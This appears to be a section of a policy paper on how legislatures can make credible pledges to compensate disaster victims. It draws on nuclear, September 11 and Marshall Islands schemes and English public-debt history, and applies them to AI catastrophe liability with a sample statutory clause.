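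| Fukushima | Statute promising aid to the operator, as the Diet decides | State bonds exchanged for cash as needed, recovered from power companies | More than ¥11 trillion by 2024 | Under 2 months for the first payments; years for disputed claims | Shrinkage, mainly through delay and narrow eligibility |

Legal form explains little of the difference. The islanders held awards from an official tribunal, the nearest thing to a court judgment in any of the four schemes, but received the smallest share of what they were owed. The September 11 claimants did far better, although no court can review the special master's decisions. Japan's clause was hardly firmer than the American nuclear pledge, but the Diet acted on it within months.

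Enforceable rights can still have value. The insurers and the owners of spent fuel could rely on court judgments and a permanent appropriation to pay them, a combination that none of the three American schemes gave victims. In Japan, the victims' right to sue TEPCO for all their losses probably helped, because it created a debt that would have bankrupted the company without state aid.

Funding matters more clearly, and the best evidence comes from changes within a single scheme. September 11 claimants faced cuts of up to 70 percent under the capped appropriation in place in January 2019, but were paid in full under the open-ended one in place by January 2020. The claimants in both years were largely the same kind of people, with the same illnesses and the same allies in Congress. The radiation programme's capped funds also ran short within a year, whether Congress set the amount annually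 or ten years ahead, and the programme stopped issuing IOUs to claimants when its funding became open-ended.

But legislators choose how to fund a scheme, and they may give open-ended funding to groups they already intend to pay. This makes the effect of the funding hard to separate from the victims' political strength. Most Marshall Islanders live outside the United States and cannot vote in its elections. The September 11 victims included thousands of firefighters and police officers with strong unions, and members of Congress from both parties supported them. This fits research on disaster relief, which found that American aid depended on television coverage when the disaster was abroad and on votes when it was at home.

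The radiation victims fall between the two. Many were uranium miners from the Navajo Nation or lived in small towns in the rural West. Congress revived their compensation programme in 2025 with much wider eligibility, after Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, pressed for two years to include people in his state. The wider eligibility raised the cost but gave more legislators a reason to vote for the bill.

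Even victims with strong political support had to lobby repeatedly for money. Advocates for the September 11 victims won new funding laws in 2010, 2015, 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2026. Each campaign relied on sick people, some of whom died during it. Open-ended funding reduced the burden of campaigning, which may be its greatest benefit to a group that will have fewer political supporters in thirty years than it has today.

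There is a risk of circular reasoning here, because a group may be called strong only because it was paid. Four cases chosen because they are well documented are not enough to establish which cause matters most, particularly when several causes would produce the same result. The Marshall Islanders had a fixed fund, closed courts and no votes, so we cannot tell from their case which of the three did the most damage. Japan differs from the United States in so many ways that its success may owe little to the design of its scheme. The American promises were made to people who had already been hurt, so they are an imperfect test of a promise to people who have not yet been hurt.

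All four losses were also small relative to the resources of the state that faced them. The September 11 fund's awards in 2025 came to about 26 cents of every $1,000 the federal government spent. The $2.3 billion in property awards to the Marshall Islanders equals about three hours of federal spending at the 2025 rate, so the United States could easily have afforded them. Fukushima's estimated cost is much larger, but it is about 4 percent of Japan's annual national income, and Japan is spreading it over decades. No government in these cases had to find hundreds of billions of dollars within a year or two while the disaster was also reducing its tax revenue.

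## Which design features make a pledge harder to break

England's kings often needed large sums in an emergency, usually a war, and they often broke their promises to lenders. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. He paid that year's interest but not the principal, then stopped paying interest too, and the lenders waited until 1628 for their money. By 1697 English governments were borrowing far more than James had. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) attributed the increase to institutions that had made the state's promises harder to break. Several devices that a legislature could attach to a compensation pledge resemble what the English did.

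### How English lenders came to trust the state

Reputation had failed to restrain the kings because they could lose the throne in a war, which left them little reason to protect their long-term credit. In 1672 Charles II stopped repaying more than a million pounds of short-term debt. He replaced it with long-term debt, and much of the interest on that was still unpaid when the Glorious Revolution of 1688 removed his brother, James II.

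After 1688 the king needed Parliament's agreement to change the terms of a loan, and Parliament represented the kind of people who lent him money. He could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against him. Parliament attached a new tax to each long-term loan to pay the interest, and in 1698 it created a separate fund to cover any shortfall. From 1694 the government's loans went through the Bank of England, which the lenders owned. A government that missed its interest payments would have found it hard to draw on its current loan.

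North and Weingast's main evidence is the growth of the debt, from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697 and £78 million in 1750, while prices hardly changed. But the government also wanted far more money than before, because it was fighting France. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that the government's interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars. Sussman and Yafeh's working paper *Constitutions and Commitment* reports that the extra return lenders demanded for risk even rose. Lenders evidently trusted the state enough to hold much more of its debt, but they took a generation or more to treat that debt as safe.

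Later historians also doubt that Parliament's backing was enough. The essays in *Questioning Credible Commitment* argue that creditors needed several kinds of assurance. Murphy's *Demanding 'credible commitment'* shows that supporters of the new system of borrowing held the government to account in print and through direct action when its promises looked doubtful.

The English lenders had money and allies in Parliament, which most disaster victims would lack. They were also protected because, once Parliament had assigned a tax to a loan, the interest continued unless king and Parliament both agreed to stop it. Either could therefore block a breach of the promise. Under the Price-Anderson Act, by contrast, victims get nothing above the cap unless the House, the Senate and normally the President all agree to pay, so each can block compensation.

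### Why later politicians leave a commitment alone

James Madison, who did much to design the US Constitution, feared that written rights would be mere "parchment barriers" against a determined majority. He put more trust in institutions such as separate branches of government. Levinson objects that a majority strong enough to repeal a policy may also be strong enough to abolish the court or board that protects it. For example, when the Federalist party lost power in 1801, it tried to keep its influence through the courts. The new Republican majority in Congress repealed the Federalists' judiciary act and began impeaching Federalist judges.

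Institutions often survive anyway, and Levinson collects several reasons. People need a settled way to resolve disputes, and agreeing on a new one is difficult. Parties that expect to alternate in power may accept an independent court that frustrates them today because it will frustrate their opponents later. Lawyers, lobbyists and officials spend years learning to work within an institution and resist changes that would make that knowledge less useful. Some policies also create their own supporters, as the American tax deduction for mortgage interest has among homeowners. Chafetz, in *The Political Animal and the Ethics of Constitutional Commitment*, adds that people may feel morally obliged to accept the community's judgment of the public good.

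A compensation pledge has little of this support because it pays nobody in an ordinary year. Levinson suggests that people fight harder over outcomes than over procedures, which may be why institutions tend to outlast policies. A pledge is therefore probably safer if breaking it would also damage something politicians need for other purposes, such as the ordinary courts or the market for government debt.

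### Money that needs no further vote

A permanent appropriation makes a pledge harder to break because payment goes ahead unless the legislature acts to stop it. The United States has no such appropriation for accidents involving warship reactors. According to the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, the President may pay these claims from contingency funds or ask Congress for the money. President Gerald Ford referred to "prompt, adequate and effective compensation" in his 1976 order on the subject, but a large accident would soon exhaust the contingency funds. Tax refunds, by contrast, come from a permanent appropriation with no fixed amount, because Congress recognised that nobody could calculate the total in advance.

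An open-ended appropriation cannot run out, which prevents the kind of cuts that September 11 claimants faced. It does less to stop officials from stalling. Gordon points out in *Statutory Contracts* that when money never expires, officials face no deadline for spending it. During a government shutdown, the US Internal Revenue Service still has unlimited authority to pay refunds but no money for the staff who process them. A careful drafter would therefore fund salaries in the same appropriation, set a deadline for each payment and require interest on late payments.

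A later legislature can still repeal a permanent appropriation, though it has to do so openly. On a Niskanen Center podcast, Stuart Kasdin, who has studied budget rules, said that entitlements and tax provisions help programmes survive a change of power, but that health and welfare programmes have a harder time. The main drawback is that the spending is hard to predict. The Congressional Budget Office expected the energy and climate parts of a 2022 law, mostly open-ended tax credits, to cost $391 billion over ten years. Credit Suisse later estimated about $800 billion.

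A legislature can also set money aside before the disaster, in which case it matters who holds it. The typical American trust fund is an account within the Treasury, which credits the fund with government securities and spends the cash on other things. The government must therefore tax or borrow when claims arrive. Patashnik (2000), in *Conclusions*, the last chapter of a book on these funds, found that they had made politicians keep long-term promises but had not set aside the resources to pay for them. Such a fund could compensate disaster victims without a new vote, up to its balance. But Congress could cancel that balance fairly easily, because it would be a debt owed by one part of the government to another.

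Money is much safer outside the treasury. If the legislature gives $42 billion to a private trustee, under a trust it cannot revoke, for anyone harmed by the imaginary plant, officials have nothing to withhold. Victims can sue the trustee, who has no sovereign immunity, and a law seizing the money would probably be a taking of property, for which the US Constitution requires compensation. The trust can still run short, and would pay only half of the uncovered losses if they came to $84 billion.

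Giving a trustee the money in advance would also be expensive. If the government borrows the $42 billion at 4 percent and the trustee earns 3 percent, the difference costs $420 million a year, as much as the expected cost of the pledge over the plant's whole life. If thirty plants shared one fund, the annual cost would fall to $14 million per plant, but the victims of a second accident might find the fund empty.

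### Rights that victims can take to court

A signed contract entitles people to damages even after a repeal, but newcomers and people not yet born cannot sign one. The government could sign with a trustee for their benefit. American courts let outsiders enforce a government contract if it was clearly meant to benefit a group they belong to. One court has applied this rule to Medicaid patients whose nursing homes had contracts with the state. But courts start by presuming that any benefit to outsiders was incidental, so the contract should state plainly that anyone the accident harms may enforce it.

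How damages are measured matters just as much. Federal contracts often allow officials to cancel for the government's convenience and pay mainly for work done and expenses incurred so far. Gordon would treat many spending laws as contracts, but would usually limit damages to what people had spent in reliance on them. That would be worth a lot to a company with a half-built factory, but a family that had paid $10 a year for twenty years might get back $200 instead of the promised $500,000. A contract for disaster victims would need to rule out cancellation for convenience and set damages at the promised sum.

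Such a contract has a drawback for the state, which cannot reduce its promise when circumstances change. The trustee also needs a budget for lawyers and enough independence to sue the government that appointed it.

Explicit consent to suit lets victims take the government to court and, in the United States, gives them access to the Judgment Fund. It costs the government almost nothing until a disaster happens. But litigation is slow, and Congress can withdraw its consent, as it did with the holders of gold bonds. Stronger wording cannot prevent Congress from doing so, though a fund held by a private trustee would give victims someone else to sue.

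An independent claims body can approve awards that the government of the day would prefer to refuse. Levinson argues that such a body works as a commitment only if its members continue to share the aims of the legislators who created it, and if it keeps its authority after those legislators have gone. Central banks are the usual example of commitment through an independent body. A claims body can also spare victims a lawsuit, but the Marshall Islands tribunal showed that awards are worth little without the money to pay them. If the legislature provides open-ended funding, unelected people control a potentially enormous sum.

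### Giving other people a reason to want payment

Victims who could sell their awards might gain allies in the banks and investment funds that bought them. Suppose the government owes a family $500,000 in ten yearly instalments of $50,000, starting in a year's time. A bank that fully trusted the government might discount the payments at 3 percent a year and offer about $427,000. The family would have most of its money at once, and the bank would lobby the government to make the payments. American law forbids most sales of claims against the federal government before officials have approved payment, so the pledge would need an exception.

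English history suggests that letting victims sell their claims would not by itself make a pledge safe. Lenders could already sell some of the government's notes under the later Stuart kings, but Charles II still stopped payment in 1672. Tradable debt became safer once its owners had influence in Parliament. Transferability also does nothing before an accident, because nobody has a claim to sell yet, and it helps victims least when the pledge is in doubt. A bank that demanded 10 percent for the risk would offer the family only about $307,000, and if the government then paid in full, the bank would keep the gain. A government that wanted to default would also find it easier to refuse speculators than sick people. Roosevelt appealed to resentment of speculators in the gold cases.

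A pledge made by treaty is also owed to foreign governments. Under the 1997 Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, member states contribute to an international fund after a serious nuclear accident. The U.S. Code's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage contingent cost allocation* requires American nuclear suppliers to cover the U.S. share when the accident is abroad. They must pay within 60 days of receiving notice, or in five yearly instalments, and the Treasury can pass on the money "without further appropriation and without fiscal year limitation". Under the same law, a later statute can lower the treaty's minimum level of liability only by naming the section and explicitly overriding it, which protects the minimum from accidental repeal.

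American victims above the Price-Anderson cap have neither of these protections. Congress had a commercial reason to be more careful with the treaty, which, according to the law's findings, benefits American suppliers facing "potentially unlimited liability". After an accident in the United States, the treaty would bring in at most a few hundred million dollars from abroad. Other governments would have little reason to complain if Congress then neglected its own citizens' remaining losses.

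Congress can override a treaty in American courts by passing a later statute, though this does some diplomatic harm. A treaty can also work against victims, as when an agreement between governments barred Marshall Islanders from taking their claims to court.

### Writing the pledge into the constitution

A constitutional provision would stop an ordinary majority from repealing the pledge. The Illinois constitution, for example, forbids the state from reducing its public workers' pensions. In 2013, when the state's pension funds were about $100 billion short, the legislature reduced the benefits anyway, citing a fiscal emergency. The state supreme court struck down the law in 2015. The ruling preserved the workers' legal right to their pensions but did not close the shortfall.

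A constitutional clause for future disaster victims would have fewer defenders than one for pensioners, and judges or legislators might read "full compensation" narrowly. The clause would also have to authorise payment and let victims sue, or the promise could go unfunded. The biggest obstacle is passing it. Amending the US Constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and correcting a mistake in the clause would be equally hard.

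### Where each device leaves a gap

The grid below shows whether each device, used alone and drafted well, would prevent each failure in the United States. "Partly" means the device would make the failure slower, more public or more expensive for the government.

| Device | Repeal | No appropriation | Officials withhold money | No remedy in court | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent, open-ended appropriation | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
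| Trust fund inside the treasury | Partly | Up to its balance | Partly | No | No |
| Money held by a private trustee | Mostly | Up to its balance | Yes | Yes, against the trustee | No |
| Contract with households or a trustee | Mostly | Partly, through court judgments | Partly | Partly | Mostly |
| Explicit consent to suit | No | Partly, through court judgments | Partly | Yes, until withdrawn | No |
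| Independent claims body | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Transferable claims | Partly, after awards | Partly, after awards | Partly, after awards | No | Partly, after awards |
| Treaty obligation | Partly | Only if a statute provides money | Partly | Rarely | No |
| Constitutional provision | Yes | Only if it authorises payment | Partly | Only if it allows lawsuits | Partly |

No row is complete, mainly because protecting the money conflicts with promising enough of it. A legislature can put a fixed sum beyond its successors' reach, but that sum may be too small. It can promise to cover losses of any size, but then the money must come from future taxes and borrowing, which its successors control. Combining devices reduces this problem. For example, a private trust could pay for the first years of treatment and housing, while a contract and the Judgment Fund covered later claims.

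A pledge to companies is harder to break than a pledge to victims because a liability cap does not require anyone to pay the company. Once claims reach the limit, courts stop making the company pay. Congress cannot defeat the cap by failing to appropriate money, and officials have nothing to withhold. Where companies do need payment, they usually have a contract in their own name. A feature that strengthens the cap or the contract can therefore work while victims receive nothing. It helps victims only if they can enforce it themselves, or if the company loses its protection when they go unpaid.

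### The case for keeping discretion

Commitment is most valuable when legislators can judge better before a crisis than during it. For an unfamiliar kind of disaster, they may judge better once it has happened. Legislators responding twenty years after the pledge will know how many people were hurt, which treatments work and what else the country needs. If the accident happens during a war, they might reasonably pay for medical care and housing at once and for lost property later. A contract with fixed payment dates would make that delay a breach.

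A binding pledge also puts its beneficiaries ahead of other people in need. Suppose a flood does $42 billion of uninsured damage in the same year as the accident. The plant's neighbours would receive full compensation, while the flood's victims would receive whatever relief Congress chose to give them. The neighbours could reply that they accepted a dangerous plant for the country's benefit because of the promise. That is a good argument for compensating people who knew about the pledge and relied on it, but it doesn't apply to someone harmed by the accident while passing through the area.

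The democratic objection depends on who is binding whom. Brookings' *Political Myopia and Policy Commitment Devices* (2016) defends constitutional rules with an old saying that they are limits imposed "by Peter when sober on Peter when drunk". Levinson warns that a commitment may instead let one group extend its power over another. A government that expects to lose the next election could sign generous contracts because its opponents would have to honour them. Setting a maximum amount would limit this abuse, as would letting later legislatures close the pledge to new plants while honouring it for existing ones.

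The last objection is that companies will take less care if they expect the state to pay. The direct effect is small when a cap is already in place. The imaginary plant's operator and insurers pay $48 billion whether or not the victims receive the other $42 billion, so the cap already weakens the operator's reason to prevent larger losses. The pledge could still reduce safety indirectly, by making the cap easier to defend and giving the neighbours less reason to press for precautions. If the state could recover its payments from the industry over the following decades, as Japan does, companies would have more reason to take care and to watch each other.

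## What would make a pledge to AI catastrophe victims believable

An AI catastrophe could be an epidemic that terrorists start with a model's help, or a power grid collapse caused by AI agents (systems that act with little human supervision). Researchers and insurers have proposed several ways to pay for such losses, most of them borrowed from the nuclear industry. None of these proposals clearly requires the state to pay the victims themselves.

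### Who would receive the promise

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed making developers of the most advanced models solely liable for catastrophic losses, without proof of fault and up to a cap, and requiring them to carry insurance. Trout argued that a company can never pay more than it has, so victims would do better with compulsory insurance and a cap well above the company's assets than with an unlimited claim against a bankrupt company. Trout doubted that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expected it only to make them do less.

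This plan gives victims a legal claim only against the developer and its insurer, so they could not sue the businesses that had used the model. With a cap of $200 billion, if a catastrophe caused $300 billion in losses, no company would owe the remaining $100 billion.

Trout proposed a compulsory state insurance programme for losses too large to insure privately. Developers would pay a fee each time they trained a large new model, and the state would indemnify them. An agency would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers, using a formula designed to reward honest answers most. Developers could probably enforce the indemnity as a contract, as nuclear companies can. But Trout recommended spending the fees on programmes such as safety research, which would leave no reserve for claims. Trout also suggested an expiry date or a gradual transfer of the risk to companies. An expiry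 date closed the radiation compensation programme to new claims in 2024.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private money cover more of the losses before the state pays. Developers would form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If one developer could not pay everything it owed, the others might have to pay the rest, and the state would cover losses beyond that. In return, the state could demand security measures, information or premiums.

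They do not say what legal form the state's promise would take, and they describe the American nuclear scheme as three layers of cover, with the government providing the third. This overstates the government's commitment, because above the liability cap for a large reactor it has promised only that Congress will act. A legislature that relied on this description might copy the nuclear scheme and wrongly believe it had covered the victims.

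Two other proposals are mainly about keeping insurers in the market. In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) suggested federal reinsurance for the rarest and largest losses, with the government covering part of what insurers owe. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) urged Congress to prepare a layered backstop for losses that hit many policyholders at once, but to introduce it in stages.

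*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) relies on a mutual whose members would have a reason to enforce safety standards on each other because they would share the losses. A proposal published on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make developers share any liability that one of them could not meet, which would increase the money available to victims.

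| Proposal | Who receives the promise | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| Trout, capped liability | Victims, from developers | Claim for damages, backed by compulsory insurance |
| Trout, state insurance programme | Developers, from the state | Indemnity in return for a fee |
| Trout and colleagues | Developers and insurers, from the state | Backstop above private cover, form left open |
| Stetler | Insurers, from the state | Reinsurance |
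| Allen | Probably insurers, from the state | Layered backstop |
| Dattani | Developers, from their own mutual | Insurance policy |
| Oxford Law Blogs | Victims, from the whole industry | Shared liability |

A state's promises to developers and insurers help victims only if someone is legally liable to those victims. If a court finds that a developer owes them nothing, the state owes nothing under its indemnity either.

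### The case for keeping developers fully liable

The Trump administration has rejected the idea of taking on this risk for developers. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that a government "liability shield" would be "good business for them, bad business for the American people" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He also told Congress that month that the best way to guarantee safety was to ensure that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). In October he repeated that AI companies must own their risks (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, has likewise argued that existing liability laws would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump’s AI Liability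 Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

Bessent has a good argument against a free indemnity, which would give developers less reason to take care. The argument is much weaker against a pledge to victims, because the state could pay the victims first and then recover the money from the developers, who would be no better off than without the pledge.

Full liability also leaves victims with only what the developers can pay, and current law may not make anyone liable. The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to an AI agent acting alone. Stanciuc reported a warning from Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, without anyone being legally responsible. Courts have had few chances to decide whether the company that built a model or the customer who used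 it is responsible. The Price-Anderson pledge covers only legal liability, so an AI pledge with the same wording might not cover victims when no one is legally liable.

Several proposals in Congress would make it easier to hold developers liable. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want developers to be liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. In October, Representative Lori Trahan released the draft CLAIM Act to help third parties sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). It would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

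Another bill, the AI LEAD Act, would let individuals and groups of victims sue in federal court, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. A Senate discussion draft would allow claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* explains.

The model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is unusually favourable to victims. They would not have to prove a defect, and they could collect the full amount from any developer involved in building the AI model. They would have six years to sue after discovering an injury, which would help people who fell ill late. But like the other bills, it deals with claims against companies, and its main provisions include neither compulsory insurance nor public money for losses the companies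 cannot pay.

Weil would use lawsuits over smaller accidents to make developers pay for catastrophes in advance. Suppose an AI system causes $10 million in damage, and a court decides that the incident carried a one in a thousand chance of a $300 billion catastrophe. Weil would let the court add $300 million in punitive damages. Trout objects that courts would have to guess such probabilities and that the awards might violate the Constitution's guarantee of due process. The second objection has some force, because the Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the actual harm will rarely be constitutional. In this example, they would be 30 times the harm.

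The threat of punitive damages over an earlier accident could prevent a catastrophe, but it would do little for the victims if one happened. Those damages normally go to the person who sued over the earlier accident, and the developer might have nothing left to pay victims by the time of the catastrophe.

The administration's own position has also shifted. On October 9, 2026, its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Five weeks later, its officials urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, to encourage companies to report incidents, according to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). This advice applied to regulators and did not affect victims' right to sue, but it shows that a government's policy on AI liability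 can soften quickly, even without a catastrophe. The leading AI companies had also signed a nonbinding safety agreement with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". The Price-Anderson pledge is likewise largely a moral commitment rather than a legal one.

### How an AI catastrophe differs from a nuclear accident

A pledge to compensate victims of an AI catastrophe would be more believable if it fixed a threshold for what counts as one. Otherwise, a government that did not want to pay could deny that a catastrophe had happened. The law defines a nuclear accident, which happens at a known plant, but there is no agreed definition of an AI catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute would set the threshold at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used more than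 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a draft bill on when the government could block a model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). An incident that killed 60 people would meet Anthropic's threshold but might not meet the institute's.

Disputes about causes would weaken the pledge further. If terrorists used a model to help make a pathogen, the developer could argue that they would have succeeded without it. The company would hold much of the evidence, and researchers do not yet agree on how far they can trust the tools for explaining a model's actions. The radiation programme offers a partial solution. It paid people who had lived downwind and developed a listed cancer, and it did not make them prove that a test had caused the cancer. An AI statute could require one official finding that an AI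 system had contributed to the event. Each victim would then have to prove only that the event had harmed them.

The harm could also cross borders. Three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80 percent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so one fault could affect many countries. Foreign victims would have little reason to trust an American pledge, because they cannot vote in American elections and US disaster relief abroad has depended on news coverage. They could also compete with American victims for the developers' money. If half of a $50 billion private fund went abroad, the American shortfall would grow by $25 billion. Foreign governments might press the United States to pay, but a treaty would give them much more leverage.

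The size of the potential losses is a more serious problem. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that direct health losses from Covid-19 exceeded $10 trillion in the United States alone, well over a year of federal spending at the 2025 rate. Even a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if businesses stopped using AI and insurers withdrew their cover. A promise to compensate everyone in full after such a loss would be hard to believe, whatever its legal form. A capped promise is more credible, though it may leave much of the loss uncovered.

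An AI catastrophe could also damage the finances of those who are supposed to pay. The largest AI-related companies have produced about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500 index of American shares since ChatGPT's release in 2022, according to the same paper. If their value collapsed, developers could go bankrupt, their mutual could weaken, and tax revenue could fall. If no working government survives, a pledge is worthless. That possibility is a reason to prevent catastrophes, but it does not make a pledge less useful for those a state can survive.

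Some differences make an AI pledge more credible. With a threshold of $1 billion, the pledge might apply fairly often, which would give the public a record to judge. Being trusted would be worth about ten times as much to the government if the pledge applied once a decade instead of once a century, by the same rough calculation as for access to credit. The record would still be limited evidence, because a government that paid $1 billion promptly might refuse to pay $250 billion.

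Victims spread across the country would also have more members of Congress on their side than the neighbours of one plant would. This helped the radiation programme, which Congress revived after widening it to more states. The advantage would shrink in a very large catastrophe, because most taxpayers would be victims and would in effect be compensating themselves.

Congress has not yet capped AI developers' liability. The nuclear industry had its cap for 18 years before Congress made any pledge about losses above it. If AI developers ask for a cap, legislators can refuse unless victims get an enforceable promise of compensation at the same time. Courts are unlikely to require such a promise, because the Supreme Court accepted a much vaguer one in *Duke Power*.

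### Three clauses and a $300 billion loss

Suppose an AI catastrophe causes $300 billion of direct damage in the United States, and developers and insurers can pay $50 billion. That $50 billion is a generous assumption, since Trout and colleagues hope for insurance with limits in the billions by 2030. Victims would depend on the government for the other $250 billion.

The legislature could have made one of three commitments: a pledge like the one in Price-Anderson, a duty to pay backed by a permanent appropriation, or a contract with an independent trustee who holds $30 billion outside the treasury. The probabilities below are assumptions based on the facts that the pledge creates no debt, that payments under the appropriation continue unless Congress stops them, and that a contract can lead to damages even after a repeal. The calculation also assumes that the government pays either everything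 it promised or nothing.

| Clause | Assumed chance of full payment by the state | Expected payment | Payment if the state refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson-style pledge | 50% of $250 billion | $125 billion | Nothing |
| "Shall pay" with a permanent appropriation | 80% of $250 billion | $200 billion | Nothing |
| Contract with an outside fund | $30 billion for certain, plus 85% of $220 billion | $217 billion | $30 billion |

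The contract ranks ahead of the duty to pay only if the duty's chance of payment is below about 87 percent, and nobody can estimate these chances that precisely. If that chance rises from 80 to 90 percent, the duty's expected payment becomes $225 billion, the highest of the options. The pledge is much further behind, because its chance of payment would have to rise from 50 to 80 percent just to match the duty's original expected payment.

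Removing the fund would lower the contract's expected payment by only $4.5 billion, to $212.5 billion. The fund mainly helps victims whom the government refuses to pay. If 600,000 people have each lost $500,000, private cover gives them about $83,000 each, and the fund raises that to about $133,000.

A larger fund could also make the government more willing to pay the rest. In the earlier model, the government loses 50 cents for each dollar it pays and $100 billion if it breaks its promise. Paying $250 billion would cost it a net $125 billion, so it would refuse. With a $30 billion fund, it would still owe $220 billion, at a net cost of $110 billion, and would still refuse. With a $50 billion fund, it would owe $200 billion, at a net cost of $100 billion, and would pay. The extra $20 billion in the fund would therefore secure another $200 billion for the victims.

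If developers together paid $3 billion a year into a fund, it would reach $30 billion in ten years, but it would hold only $6 billion if a catastrophe happened after two. The government could avoid this shortfall by borrowing the full amount at the start and recovering it from developers. Legislators could decide how large the fund should be by adapting a yearly exercise from the federal terrorism insurance programme, as AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* suggests. That programme requires insurers to estimate the cost of attacks unlike any they have seen.

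### A sample clause

The following clause combines the duty to pay with the contract and the fund.

> (a) The United States shall pay each person the full amount of any direct loss from a covered AI event that no other source has paid within 90 days of a claim, whether or not anyone is legally liable for it. A direct loss is the cost of a death, injury, illness or damage to property in the United States, including income lost because of an injury or illness. (b) A covered AI event is one to which an AI system materially contributed and which, within 12 months, caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of damage to property in the United States. An independent Claims Board shall decide within 60 days of an application whether an event is covered. If the Board misses that deadline, any applicant may ask the Court of Federal Claims to decide. (c) The right to payment arises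 when the event occurs, and a claim for an illness falls due on diagnosis. No later law shall reduce the right to payment for an event that has already occurred. (d) There is appropriated, from any money in the Treasury not otherwise appropriated, whatever is necessary to pay these claims and the staff who decide them, to remain available until spent. Payments for one event shall not exceed $250 billion in 2026 prices. If claims exceed that limit, the Board shall put medical care and housing first and reserve a share for later illnesses. (e) The Secretary of the Treasury shall sign a contract on these terms with a private trustee, for the benefit of everyone with a right to payment. Any of them may enforce the contract, and damages for breach shall equal the sums promised. The trustee shall hold $30 billion outside the Treasury, none of it in shares of AI companies, and shall pay claims from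 it first. (f) A person still unpaid 90 days after a claim falls due may sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims for the sum owed and interest. (g) Any limit on AI developers' liability shall apply only while the United States pays what it owes under this section. The United States shall recover its payments through a yearly charge on AI developers.

| Words | Reason |
|---|---|
| "shall pay each person" | Creates a debt to the victims, who do not have to rely on a promise to a company |
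| "direct loss" | Leaves out the general economic slowdown, which could cost trillions |
| "no other source has paid within 90 days" | Makes private money pay first without leaving victims to wait for long lawsuits |
| "whether or not anyone is legally liable" | Covers harm by an AI agent for which current law may hold nobody responsible |
| "materially contributed" | Requires one finding about the event, so that each victim need not prove the model's role |
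| "100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion" | Stops officials from redefining a catastrophe afterwards, and lets smaller events build a record of payment |
| "any applicant may ask the Court" | Prevents a government from blocking claims by leaving the board's seats empty |
| "arises when the event occurs" | Gives people who fall ill later a right that exists before Congress can react to the cost |
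| "falls due on diagnosis" | Starts the six-year limit on lawsuits only when a person knows of the illness |
| "No later law shall reduce" | Cannot bind Congress, but supports the victims' argument that their claims are already property |
| "There is appropriated" | Allows payment without another vote |
| "and the staff who decide them" | Keeps claims moving when other government offices lack money |
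| "to remain available until spent" | Removes the expiry date that a pocket rescission depends on |
| "shall not exceed $250 billion in 2026 prices" | Limits the burden on later taxpayers while protecting the maximum from inflation |
| "medical care and housing first" | Settles in advance who has priority if the money runs short |
| "reserve a share for later illnesses" | Keeps early claimants from using up the money |
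| "Any of them may enforce it" | Overcomes the presumption that outsiders cannot enforce a government contract |
| "damages for breach shall equal the sums promised" | Prevents a court from awarding only what victims spent in reliance on the promise |
| "outside the Treasury" | Puts $30 billion beyond the reach of officials who want to withhold it |
| "none of it in shares of AI companies" | Protects the fund from a crash that the catastrophe itself might cause |
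| "may sue the United States" | Gives consent to lawsuits, and access to the permanent fund for court judgments |
| "and interest" | Makes delay expensive for the government |
| "apply only while the United States pays" | Gives developers a reason to lobby for the victims |
| "yearly charge on AI developers" | Keeps the pledge from becoming the liability shield that Bessent rejected |

Congress could still repeal subsections (a) to (d) before a catastrophe. The contract would survive the repeal, but Congress could also withdraw the government's consent to be sued, and victims might then receive only the trustee's $30 billion. In a catastrophe with $10 trillion of direct losses, the $250 billion maximum would cover only 2.5% of them, even if the government fully kept its promise.
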